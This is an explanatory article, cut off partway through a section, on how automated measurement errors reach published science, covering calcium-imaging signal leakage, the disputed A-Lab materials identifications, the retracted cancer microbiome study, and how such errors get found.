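Calcium imaging has a version of this problem in which the signal changes over time. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium flows into the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. A microscope films hundreds or thousands of neurons in a living animal. Software works out each neuron's footprint, meaning the pixels it occupies and how strongly it lights each one, and then estimates the neuron's brightness in every frame. A brief rise in that brightness is called a transient.

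Footprints overlap, because the microscope collects some light from above and below the plane of focus and because neurons send thin branches past one another. Let a and b be the footprints of two neurons, written as lists of pixel weights and scaled to unit norm, so that the squared weights in each list add up to 1. If f_a(t) and f_b(t) are their activities, the image at time t is

y(t) = f_a(t) × a + f_b(t) × b + noise.

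Suppose the software has found neuron a but missed neuron b. The best estimate of a's activity, in the sense of leaving the smallest squared difference from the image, is then a·y(t), the sum over all pixels of weight times brightness. Putting in the expression for y(t) gives

estimate for a = f_a(t) + (a·b) × f_b(t) + noise,

because a·a = 1. Leaving out neuron b therefore adds a copy of its activity to the record of neuron a, scaled by the overlap a·b.

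In a simple case, each footprint covers 100 pixels evenly, so every weight is 0.1. If the neurons share 20 pixels, a·b = 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2. When b produces a transient of height 10, a appears to produce one of height 2. If the noise in a's record has a standard deviation of 0.5, the false transient is four standard deviations high and looks like an ordinary, somewhat weak response.

The effect on a scientific result depends on the question being studied. Many calcium imaging studies concern place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. Suppose neuron b fires when an animal is 90 centimetres along a track, and part of its signal is assigned to neuron a. If a is actually silent throughout, it will appear to be a place cell with a field at 90 centimetres. If a has a real field at 50 centimetres, with transients of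 height 4, misassigned transients of height 2 shift the average position of its activity, weighted by height, to (4 × 50 + 2 × 90) / 6, or about 63 centimetres.

Gauthier, Koay and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and correcting false transients in calcium imaging*, found that popular programs for estimating activity attributed 10% to 20% of transients to the wrong cell. After they removed the contamination from one hippocampal dataset, the number of place cells fell by 15%, and 19% of the place fields shifted by more than 10 centimetres. They traced the errors to overlapping cells and branches that the software had outlined badly or missed.

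Overlap alone does no such harm if the software knows both footprints. It can then estimate the two activities together, and with r standing for a·b, the solution for neuron a is

f_a(t) = [a·y(t) − r × b·y(t)] / (1 − r²),

apart from noise. The borrowed activity cancels completely. This makes the missing source the real difficulty, and it is a hard one to fix by searching more carefully, since a film of brain tissue contains many faint branches that no program will list as separate cells.

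Gauthier and colleagues therefore built a correction that does not need a complete list of sources. It models each frame as the known neuron's footprint plus a collection of small, generic patches of light, which can stand in for any unlisted source. If a transient lights up the whole footprint, the correction attributes it to the neuron. If it lights up only one edge, the patches fit better and the neuron's estimated activity stays low. A person can make the same check by averaging the frames of a suspicious transient and looking at the shape that lights up.

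Errors in the footprint carry over into the correction. If the software has drawn a neuron too large or in slightly the wrong place, a genuine transient will match the footprint badly, and the tool may discard real activity. No method of this kind can separate a neuron from a source that covers nearly the same pixels. Even when both footprints are known exactly, separating their signals multiplies the noise by 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the overlap between the footprints. An overlap of 0.2 increases the noise by 2%, but an overlap of 0.95 more than triples it.

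Most of the place cells in the corrected dataset remained place cells, and about four fifths of the place fields stayed within 10 centimetres of their original positions. Electrode recordings had also established the existence of place cells decades before calcium imaging. Misassigned signal is much more likely to distort claims about how neighbouring neurons relate to each other. If two neurons fire independently and equally strongly, and the software estimates each one without accounting for the other, an overlap of r gives their records a correlation of 2r/(1 + r²) before noise, or about 0.38 when r is 0.2. A researcher asking whether adjacent neurons respond to similar places would find that they seem to, because some of each neuron's signal is assigned to the other. The same kind of error makes a T cell in a tumour seem to express tumour genes.

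## Did an autonomous laboratory correctly identify the materials it made?

Materials scientists make a similar mistake when they assign a set of X-ray peaks to the wrong material. A well-documented dispute of this kind concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It mixes powders, heats them, measures the products and uses the results to choose its next experiment. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Critics replied that none of the compounds was new and that the software had misidentified most of them. *Nature*, which published the paper, issued a correction in January 2026.

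### From a powder to a list of materials

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms, which one can picture as stacks of parallel planes. X-rays scattered by neighbouring planes reinforce each other only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between planes and θ is the angle at which the beam meets them. A powder contains a huge number of tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so for every set of planes some crystals lie at the right angle. The detector sweeps through a range of angles and records a series of peaks. Researchers plot them against 2θ, the angle through which the beam has turned.

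The peaks' positions depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because an atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons. The pattern often identifies a material, but some materials have nearly identical patterns. Many samples also contain several phases (distinct crystalline materials) with overlapping peaks.

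The A-Lab used neural networks to propose which phases were present. Szymanski and colleagues trained a separate network for each target compound on simulated patterns. They collected known structures containing the target's elements from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), added the target's predicted structure, and simulated 200 patterns for each structure, varied to imitate strained crystals, impurities and other imperfections. To analyse a real sample, the software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and chose the phase that came up most often.

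A network of this kind can only choose from the phases on its list. The A-Lab had no earlier experimental reports of its targets, so it relied on computed structures, which tend to be slightly too large. Szymanski and colleagues corrected for this with a second set of neural networks, which reduced the average error in volume from 4.0% to 1.8% on test structures. The remaining error corresponds to about 0.6% in the distance between planes, enough to move a peak at 30° by nearly 0.2°. The software therefore had to accept small mismatches when searching for a predicted compound.

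The next step was Rietveld refinement, which tests a proposed set of phases against the whole pattern. The software calculates the pattern that those phases should produce and adds a smooth background. It then adjusts the amount of each phase, the size of its repeating unit and the widths of the peaks until the calculated curve lies as close as possible to the measured one. The usual measure of the remaining misfit is

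R_wp = √[ Σ w (y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w y_obs² ],

where y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and w gives less weight to noisier points. The fitted amounts also provide an estimate of how much of the sample each phase makes up.

An expert normally decides which quantities to adjust during the refinement, and when. In the A-Lab, a program trained by reinforcement learning made these decisions. Its developers trained it on eight patterns of a single compound, Li2MnO3, and rewarded it for lowering R_wp in few steps. They then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, and it recovered roughly the right proportions. The program received a reward for a lower R_wp whether or not the proposed phase was in the sample, so this training did not teach it to reject a wrong material.

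The A-Lab stopped looking for a better recipe if the refinement indicated that the target made up more than half of the product. It also recorded which ingredients reacted to form which products, and skipped later experiments whose outcome it could infer from this record. A misidentified product could therefore end a search too early and introduce errors into later ones.

### How the wrong structure can fit

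Many of the disputed identifications depend on whether the metal atoms in a crystal are ordered. Mg3NiO4, one of the A-Lab's targets, has the same basic arrangement as table salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating. In the predicted version, each repeating cube has nickel at its corners and magnesium at the centres of its faces. In a disordered version, the two metals occupy these positions at random, and each position has a 75% chance of holding magnesium.

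The two versions differ in a few peaks. Consider the angle at which Bragg's law holds for planes one full cube apart. Two of the four metal positions in the repeating unit then scatter in step, and the other two scatter exactly out of step with them. With f for the scattering strength of an atom, the total for the ordered crystal is

(f_Ni + f_Mg) − (f_Mg + f_Mg) = f_Ni − f_Mg,

and the contributions from oxygen cancel. In the disordered crystal, all four positions have the same average strength, so the total is zero and the peak vanishes. The cube in the A-Lab's structure file is 4.203 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the X-rays of a standard copper source, Bragg's law puts the ordering peak at 2θ = 21.1°.

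The A-Lab's pattern has no peak there, as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. These chemists, led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton University and Robert Palgrave at University College London, also estimated the composition from the width of the cube. The cube is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, so the sample's width of 4.203 suggests about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in Mg3NiO4. The sample seems to have contained the right metals in the right proportions, but randomly mixed, and chemists had reported this kind of mixture by 1992.

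Powder diffraction could show whether magnesium and nickel were ordered because they have very different numbers of electrons, 12 and 28. The height of an ordering peak depends on the square of the difference in scattering strength between the two elements. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons, so ordering them in the same way would produce a peak roughly 256 times weaker. For another target, Sn2Sb2Pb4O13, Leeman and colleagues found that the predicted ordered structure and the known disordered one have almost identical patterns, so even a near-perfect fit would not show which of the two a laboratory had made.

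R_wp can barely change even when a model predicts an ordering peak that is plainly missing from the data. Suppose a pattern contains a million X-ray counts in total, each point has weight 1/y_obs, and a model fits with an R_wp of 10.0%. Σ w y_obs² is then 1,000,000, and the weighted misfit is 10,000. Now suppose the model also predicts an ordering peak 50 counts high across ten points where the detector recorded only a flat background of 100. The noise there is about 10 counts, so the missing peak would be obvious on a plot. But this error adds only 10 × 50²/100 = 250 to the misfit, and R_wp rises to 10.1%. Leeman and colleagues argue that no value of R_wp alone can establish that a model is even approximately correct.

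### The critique

The original paper classed 36 compounds as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 successes, and some had several.

| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support a conclusion | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
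| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is already known in the form reported | 3 |

A poor fit can mean that a sample contains materials the analysis missed. For Ba2ZrSnO6, the A-Lab's calculated pattern left several measured peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with four known phases. Two were leftover starting materials, and a third, BaSnO3, made up 44% of the sample. The fourth, at 21%, was BaSn0.5Zr0.5O3, which has the same composition as the target but has tin and zirconium distributed at random. If their analysis is right, most of the sample was not the target, even if this disordered phase is counted as the target.

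The fit for KMn3O6 also missed major peaks, and Leeman and colleagues thought a known layered compound, K0.3MnO2, or a mixture of similar compounds was a better explanation. The A-Lab's list of learned reactions nevertheless includes KMn3O6 as the product of potassium carbonate and manganese oxide. The software could use this entry in later experiments, but it is unknown whether the entry changed any of them.

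Some targets were hard to confirm because of how the A-Lab took its measurements. For MgV4Cu3O14, the main difference between the ordered and disordered patterns is a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. For CaNi(PO3)4, the predicted pattern is almost identical to that of Ni2(PO3)4, a known compound with no calcium. A chemical analysis would have helped show whether the calcium had entered the crystal, but the paper does not include one.

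Much of the trouble began with the choice of targets. The A-Lab's developers chose materials that the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, marked as theoretical, meaning absent from the ICSD. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the standard calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position. A known disordered compound can therefore appear in it as an unknown ordered one. Five of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in 1985 and 1986.

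Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They accepted that it had probably made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, but only one of these, CaFe2P2O9, had a convincing fit, and other researchers had already reported all three by the time the A-Lab paper appeared.

Their reanalysis also has limits. They reconstructed the measurements from the curves plotted in the paper's supplement, so their data were of lower quality than the originals, and they did not claim their fits were definitive. For many compounds, they matched the main peaks to known materials without a full refinement. Such a match weakens the claim of discovery even though it does not prove that those materials were present. A chemist who reports a new compound has to show that known ones do not explain the data equally well.

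### The replies and the correction

In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's two lead scientists, responded to Palgrave's early criticism by posting additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses (Chemistry World, 2024). He accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". His group also argued that the A-Lab offers a quick way to prove that a substance can be made. Leeman and colleagues answered that the paper contains no such proof, and that in at least 40 of the 43 cases the data can be read as showing that the A-Lab did not make the predicted material.

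Szymanski and colleagues conceded more in the corrected paper of 19 January 2026. They refined all the patterns again by hand and checked whether any known phase could explain the peaks that the A-Lab had assigned to the target, which is the test the critics had asked for. They found that a satisfactory fit required the target for 36 of the 40 compounds that the A-Lab had reported as successes. They judged the diffraction evidence for the other four inconclusive, because the target's pattern was too similar to those of known phases.

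The various totals are easy to confuse, partly because the number 36 appears in both the critique and the correction with different meanings.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 43 | All compounds reported as made in 2023, including two that needed further work by people |
| 41 | Compounds that the A-Lab reportedly made on its own in 2023 |
| 40 | The same compounds without Zn2Cr3FeO8, which is absent from the corrected list of targets |
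| 36, in the correction | Compounds among the 40 that the developers confirmed by hand |
| 36, in the critique | Compounds among the 43 that the original paper classed as full successes |

Removing Zn2Cr3FeO8 also reduced the number of targets from 58 to 57, and the success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57). The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues had examined for errors. The two lists can share at most 33 compounds, because the critique's list includes Zn2Cr3FeO8 and the two compounds that people completed by hand. The short summary printed with the corrected paper still gives the old figures of 41 novel compounds and 58 targets.

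### What "new" means, and what remains in dispute

The correction also changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". The main text now calls the targets "new to the lab", meaning that they were absent from the training data for the software that proposed recipes. That is a reasonable condition for testing whether a machine can generate a recipe without copying one. But it is a much weaker claim than the original, since a compound can be absent from the training data and still have been in the chemical literature for decades.

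The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for 38 of the 42 targets that the developers count as made or possibly made. The developers found none for the other four, CaNi(PO3)4, KBaGdWO6, KBaPrWO6 and Mn7(P2O7)4. Leeman and colleagues had already questioned the evidence for all four, citing the missing chemical analysis for CaNi(PO3)4 and very poor fits for the others. The manual refinements may have strengthened the evidence for some of them, but the corrected paper no longer presents any as a discovery.

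Of the A-Lab's products, CaFe2P2O9 comes closest to being a new material. The lab's first recipes produced either glassy samples or two stable phosphates that had little tendency to react further. The software then chose ingredients that formed a different intermediate, and the next product was 75% CaFe2P2O9. Mineralogists reported a natural form of the compound in 2023, after Szymanski and colleagues had submitted their paper but before *Nature* published it. The A-Lab was therefore not the first to report the compound, but it had apparently found a workable route to a real material that was missing from its data.

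The two sides still disagree about what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version as a success, but Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change the magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties for which someone might want the ordered material. The two groups can therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same pattern. Fitting it may require a phase with the target's composition, as the developers say, and that phase may be the known disordered compound, as the critics say.

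The original claim of novelty had a measurement problem under any definition. For two thirds of the full successes, the material would have been new mainly because of the order of its atoms, and the diffraction data either gave no evidence of that order or contradicted it. The cases with missing or unexplained peaks are errors under any definition. The correction does not settle how common these errors were, because its test establishes only that a target was present, and the target could have been a small part of the sample. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that the automated analysis is generally reliable in identifying the majority phase, but acknowledge that it may not identify mixtures conclusively. The critics' analysis of Ba2ZrSnO6 suggests that the automated analysis could also get the majority phase wrong.

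### Software that returns several answers

Some of the A-Lab's developers have since built a program that handles ambiguous patterns differently. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes how it searches databases of crystal structures for combinations of phases that could explain a pattern. The program scores candidates by how well their peaks match, adds phases to account for the remaining peaks, and tests promising combinations by Rietveld refinement. It also groups phases with the same structure so that near-duplicates do not crowd out real alternatives.

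The main change is that when several explanations fit, Fei and colleagues' program returns all of them, and an expert or another kind of measurement is then needed to choose between them. For the tin and antimony compound, an ideal result would list the known disordered structure beside the predicted ordered one. That would not reveal which was in the sample, but anyone reading the result would see the ambiguity. Fei and colleagues also released the raw diffraction patterns from their study, so critics will not have to reconstruct them from plots.

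An autonomous laboratory can use a single identification more easily than a list of possible ones, because its software has to choose the next experiment. Given a list, the software can wait for an expert, run another measurement or continue with a provisional identification. Leeman and colleagues warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse every sample.

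## How often do wrong measurements reach published papers, and how are they found?

The A-Lab's developers corrected their paper after outside chemists reanalysed its plots. Most papers never get that much attention, and nobody has a reliable figure for the share of published software measurements that are wrong. The public record consists of corrections and retractions, and little of it concerns cell counting. Even one biology paper retracted because software miscounted cells is hard to find, although nobody seems to have searched for such cases systematically. The closest cases involve other steps in image analysis.

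### Retractions over image analysis

The best documented of these cases concerns memory in fruit flies. In 2023, *Nature* published a study by Scott Waddell's group at the University of Oxford, in which flies learned to associate a colour and an odour with sugar. Part of the evidence came from voltage imaging, which films neurons carrying a marker that changes brightness with their electrical activity. After training, the odour alone appeared to excite neurons that respond to colour.

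According to The Transmitter's *Researchers retract multisensory learning paper after failed replications*, Gaby Maimon of Rockefeller University was curious about this result and asked to see the data. Maimon's team found that the recorded signals were an artefact of a processing error. Waddell's group found the same error, fixed it, and could not replicate the imaging results. The paper had 63 citations when the group retracted it in March 2026.

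The group was more guarded in its *Retraction Note* (2026), writing that pipeline errors "could have led to the contamination" of the fluorescence values. Neither account mentions machine learning or gives the size of the error. The behavioural experiments did replicate, and the group resubmitted the work without the imaging as *Multisensory learning recruits visual neurons into an olfactory memory engram* (Okray et al.). A reviewer of this version considered the proposed mechanism "more inferential" without the imaging.

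Another retraction involved a machine learning method for outlining nuclei. Fang, Zhou and Wang published the method in June 2021 and later raised concerns about it themselves, because training images had got into their test sets. Wiley's *RETRACTION* notice (2025) calls the effect on the reported performance substantial but gives no corrected figures. The inflated scores stood for four years. A laboratory that chose the model because of its scores would have trusted its outlines too much.

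Simple counting errors are reported mostly in papers that test software. *CellScore*, a paper about counting algae, found that ImageJ, a popular image analysis program, had errors ranging from 3.8% for a mutant to 29.7% for a strain that a biologist might well compare with it. The ratio between those two counts would be wrong by 25% to 35%, depending on whether each error was an overcount or an undercount. Correcting each strain by a fixed factor would not have solved the problem, because two replicates of a single strain had errors of 18.9% and 3.9%.

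Researchers also fix some errors before they publish. For *Twelve thousand recent patellogastropods from a northeastern Pacific latitudinal gradient*, a team measured limpet shells in photographs with the program AutoMorph. One version of the program drew scale bars 70% too long, so the team corrected the measurements and put warning labels on the images. The team also measured 41 shells by hand, and these lengths agreed with the program's with an R² of 0.999. R² could not have exposed a scaling error, because it stays the same when every length is multiplied by the same factor.

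### Human DNA counted as bacteria

The record is much fuller for a study that measured DNA. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, searched for microbes in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of sequencing data from tumours, normal tissue and blood. They used more than 17,000 samples from 33 types of cancer and reported a distinctive mix of microbes in nearly every type. They also trained machine learning classifiers to identify a cancer from its microbes, and most were 95% to 100% accurate. Some worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer.

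Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) published the reanalysis in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*. They became suspicious because many of the classifiers relied on microbes that were implausible in people, including ocean species and organisms from extreme environments. They then found two faults, one in the counts and one in how the original team had adjusted them.

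A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, called reads, and almost all the reads from a tumour are human. Poore's team set aside the reads that software had already matched to the human genome and treated the rest as possible microbes. But in the three cancer types that Gihawi and colleagues checked, the software had missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample.

A program called Kraken then compared the remaining reads with nearly 60,000 microbial genomes, looking for identical stretches of 31 letters. There are 4³¹ possible stretches of that length, about 4.6 billion billion, so a match is rarely a coincidence. However, many of the genomes were unfinished drafts, and some drafts contain human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Kraken could therefore match a human read perfectly to a file labelled *Streptococcus*. The database did not include the human genome, so Kraken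 could not identify human reads correctly. The A-Lab's software had a similar problem when the real material was missing from its list.

The effect on the counts was enormous. These are the averages for the three genera with the highest reported counts in 156 bladder cancer samples:

| Genus | Reads per sample in the 2020 study | Reads per sample in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
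| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

Of the bladder cancer entries for which the 2020 study reported at least 10 reads, 98.5% were at least ten times too high. Gihawi and colleagues also traced the cause in one tumour. They compared its leftover reads with a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes and got 1,434,287 matches, 98.1% of which also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the number of *Streptococcus* matches fell to 10,792.

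### How zeros became a cancer signature

Inflated counts alone do not explain why the classifiers were nearly perfect. Different centres had sequenced the samples, and technical differences between centres can look like biology. Poore's team had therefore trained the classifiers on counts adjusted by normalisation, which was meant to remove those differences. Gihawi and colleagues compared the data before and after normalisation and found that it had given many of the cancers a distinctive value.

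The clearest example is Hepandensovirus, a shrimp virus. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two. All 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had zero. After normalisation, 71 of those 79 had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore detect 90% of these cancers with a single cutoff on the normalised value, and would raise false alarms on only about 0.4% of the other samples.

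To test how well a classifier could perform using such values, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing that could distinguish one cancer from another. They replaced each zero with its normalised value and ran the original team's code on 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes. The median classifier had a recall of 0.94 and correctly rejected 90% of the tumours of other types. For 14 of the 32 cancers, the classifier did at least as well as the published one.

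Gihawi and colleagues could not tell exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, but a simple example shows how such an error can arise. Suppose one centre sequenced nearly all the samples of cancer A, another sequenced nearly all those of cancer B, and neither cancer contains a certain virus. The software estimates that values from A's centre run slightly high and subtracts 0.2 from all of them. Cancer A's zeros for the virus become −0.2 and cancer B's stay at 0, so these values now separate the two cancers almost perfectly.

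### The defence and the retraction

In February 2024, members of the original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) that the normalisation software never received the cancer types. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the software can encode cancer type through anything closely linked to it, such as the sequencing centre in the example.

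They made a better argument using the raw counts. Within each of seven sequencing centres, classifiers trained on raw counts predicted cancer type as well as those trained on normalised counts, and relied on similar microbes. The normalisation therefore cannot have created the whole signal. But a test within one centre would not detect an artificial signal caused by differences between centres. And the raw counts still included the misidentified human reads, which may differ between cancers.

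On the human reads, Sepich-Poore and colleagues estimated that only about 1% of the 60,000 genomes in their database contained human sequences. That is still about 600 genomes, and with more than a million human reads in a typical sample, even a few contaminated genomes can produce many false matches. They also objected, fairly, that some of their critics' tools did not exist in 2020. This affects how much blame they deserve, but the counts were wrong either way, and a version of the human genome was already available to add to the database.

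Sepich-Poore and colleagues also repeated the work with a cleaned database, and again with their critics' pipeline, and still found differences between cancers. They may be right that some differences exist, but the 2020 paper relied on particular counts and classifiers, and the new analyses did not make those correct.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. The editors wrote that expert reviewers had considered the criticism and the reply, and had confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were "no longer supported". By then the paper had 610 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), and had been key to founding a company, Micronoma. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports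 that Rob Knight, who led the research, later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the retraction was warranted but that the main conclusions were true.

More recent work supports the critics' view that the microbial counts were too high, but does not rule out that some tumours contain microbes. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, a follow-up from the critics' side, extended the recount to 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (2026) judged many widely reported links between microbes and tumours unreliable. It also identified one bacterium, *Streptococcus anginosus*, that made oral cancer cells grow faster in laboratory experiments.

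More than a dozen other studies had meanwhile downloaded the flawed 2020 data and published findings based on them. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a 2022 paper on predicting cancer survival after they reanalysed their data with an updated pipeline and could not reproduce the results (*Retraction Note*). The journal *iMeta* issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a paper that linked microbes to survival in adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer that the normalisation had wrongly associated with a shrimp virus.

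### How the errors came to light

These cases differ in what first made somebody look.

| Case | What exposed the error | Who noticed | Time until retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer microbiomes | Implausible microbes, then a recount from the raw reads | Outside specialists | 4.3 years |
| Fruit fly memory | Another laboratory's look at the raw data | Outside neuroscientists | 2 to 3 years |
| Nucleus segmentation | Not stated | The authors | 4 years |

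Implausible values are the easiest clue to notice, but they expose only errors that produce something absurd. Two of the three genera with the highest reported counts in the bladder cancer samples, *Streptococcus* and *Staphylococcus*, commonly live on people and would not have looked strange. If the contaminated genomes had all belonged to familiar human bacteria, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

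Checking a result against a second method or an independent dataset can expose an error that looks reasonable. Hand counts revealed the merged nuclei in the cilia study, and the A-Lab's critics found known materials that fitted its X-ray patterns. Montanari (2025), in *Nature retracts paper on novel brain cell type against authors' wishes*, describes how an outside team failed to find a newly reported cell type in another atlas of the developing brain. The team attributed the finding to stray RNA, but the original researchers still defend it.

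Raw data let an outsider repeat the measurement, as Maimon's team did with the fly recordings. Published code can show where an analysis went wrong. In a comment below the Retraction Watch report, a reader named Aaron Thomason describes rerunning the cancer study's normalisation code and finding that it had marked the shrimp virus and 57 other microbes for removal, but that they had stayed in the data. Judging by the comment, this diagnosis has not been peer reviewed, but Thomason posted the scripts, so anyone can test it.

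All these ways of finding errors depend on someone having a reason to look and the skill to investigate. The critics of the cancer study included developers of Kraken, the program that produced the counts. They downloaded data from 1,255 samples to check three types of cancer. Few published measurements will get that much work from experts.

### Why peer reviewers seldom notice

Reviewers usually receive a manuscript and its figures, and seldom have time to repeat a measurement. An error in the counts may not be visible in those figures. The cancer study's raw table had about 35 million entries, most of them zeros, and its published accuracies made the study look successful.

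People do catch errors that are visible in a published paper. *Characterizing Problematic Images in Retracted Scientific Articles*, an analysis of retractions over faulty images, attributes 88% of them to duplicated images. A reader can find a duplicate by comparing two pictures, but finding a nucleus count that is 20% too low would require the original images, the outlines of the nuclei and a lot of time to check them.

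Papers often omit details that reviewers need to question a measurement. In August 2026, *PLOS ONE* retracted a fluorescence imaging protocol for several reasons, including apparently overlapping image panels. Another concern in the notice, *Retraction* (2026), was that the paper compared brightness without reporting exposure times. A longer exposure makes the same sample look brighter, so readers could not tell whether the differences came from the cells or the camera settings. In 2025, *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on a deep learning method for screening lung cancer cells, partly because of copied text. According to the editors' notice on Hashemzadeh, Shojaeilangari and colleagues (2025), *Retraction Note*, the paper also did not report how many images were used to train the models, and the authors did not supply the images on request.

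Such omissions are common. *Imaging methods are vastly underreported in biomedical research* (Marqués, Pengo and Sanders, 2020) examined 240 articles from eight journals and found that many lacked basic details of how the researchers had obtained their images. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* (Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues, 2024) found similar gaps in 786 clinical and translational papers, all later retracted over problems with data or analysis. Only 11% stated whether their data were available, and 38% did not name their statistical software. These figures may not describe current imaging papers, because all 786 papers were retracted and were published between 2011 and early 2020.

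In 2024, Schmied and colleagues published checklists in *Nature Methods* for reporting images and image analyses, including analyses that use machine learning. No one seems to have published figures on how many papers follow them. Following them fully would make an analysis much easier to repeat, but a paper can name its model, version and settings correctly and still report a count that is too low in only one of its groups.

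### What a small number of retractions can tell us

A wrong paper is retracted only if somebody checks it, recognises the error and reports it, and the authors or editors decide that the error is serious enough. Suppose 100,000 papers rely on automated measurements and 5% of them, or 5,000, have a badly wrong main result. If outsiders reanalyse 2% of these wrong papers, recognise the error half the time, and one recognised error in five leads to a retraction, there will be 10 retractions. An error rate of 0.5% would also produce 10 if outsiders reanalysed 20% of the wrong papers. We can therefore learn very little about the error rate from the number of retractions unless we also know how many papers people have checked.

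Many wrong measurements would not qualify for retraction. A paper that reports a drug effect of 30% when it should have been 20% may need a correction at most. Editors are also unlikely to retract a paper for using its field's ordinary methods, even if those methods are biased. Schmitz, Eastwood and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Current automated 3D cell detection methods are not a suitable replacement* that biased two-dimensional counting remained widespread in neuroscience, mainly because the unbiased manual method takes so much work. Some of them worked for MBF Bioscience, which had a commercial interest in the subject, but the incentive to avoid that work is real.

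Authors also have reasons not to disclose errors. In *Opening the black box of article retractions*, Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers whose papers had been retracted over data management errors. Nearly half of the 97 respondents described the experience as extremely stressful. The changes they reported making afterwards included precautions such as double-checking code, but also never admitting to errors publicly. Fewer than 5% of the researchers contacted began the survey, so it cannot show how common that attitude is.

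The cause of a retraction can be hard to classify. Baldridge and colleagues read 884 retraction notices and found that 28% described problems with preparing or analysing data, which would include many software errors. Some notices were too vague to classify, and 31% did not state who had started the retraction. The median time to retraction was one year, far shorter than in the cancer case. The true median is probably longer, because the review used records from March 2020 and so missed any papers from the 2010s that journals retracted later.

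Measuring the error rate would require a random sample of papers instead of a collection of suspicious ones. Researchers could draw the sample from all papers published in one year whose main claim depends on automated cell segmentation, for example. They would obtain the raw images and code for each paper. Experts who did not know which experimental group each image came from would measure a random subset from every group by hand. The error rate would be the share of papers whose main effect disappears, reverses or changes by more than a limit set in advance. If the true share is around 10%, about 216 papers would be enough to estimate it to within 4 percentage points.

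Missing data would be the main obstacle. Suppose the researchers choose 200 papers, receive usable images for 120 and find serious errors in 12 of those, a rate of 10%. The rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 6%, if the other 80 papers are all sound, to 46%, if they all contain serious errors. Careless laboratories may be less able to find their old images, so the true figure could well be above 10%. A journal could avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring authors to deposit their images before publication and then auditing a random sample.

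## Can the training labels and the processed images themselves be wrong?

Scientists usually judge segmentation software against outlines drawn by people, and an audit of published papers would rely on people too. But human outlines can be wrong, and a network trained on them learns to repeat the mistakes. Some pipelines also process images before measuring them, using networks that fill in detail learned from other images. In both cases, the final measurement can be wrong even if every later step works correctly.

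### Nuclei drawn too large

Measuring the error in human outlines requires a boundary that does not depend on anyone's judgement. Sonneck, Zhao and Chen (2023), in *On the risk of manual annotations in 3D confocal microscopy image segmentation*, obtained one from lamin B1, a protein that marks the envelope around the nucleus. They used three-dimensional images of human stem cells with a dye in the DNA and a fluorescent tag on lamin B1. The dyed nucleus appears as a bright ball with blurred edges, especially at the top and bottom. Lamin B1 appears as a thin shell and blurs much less. Someone clicked inside each nucleus, and a standard algorithm expanded from that point to the shell.

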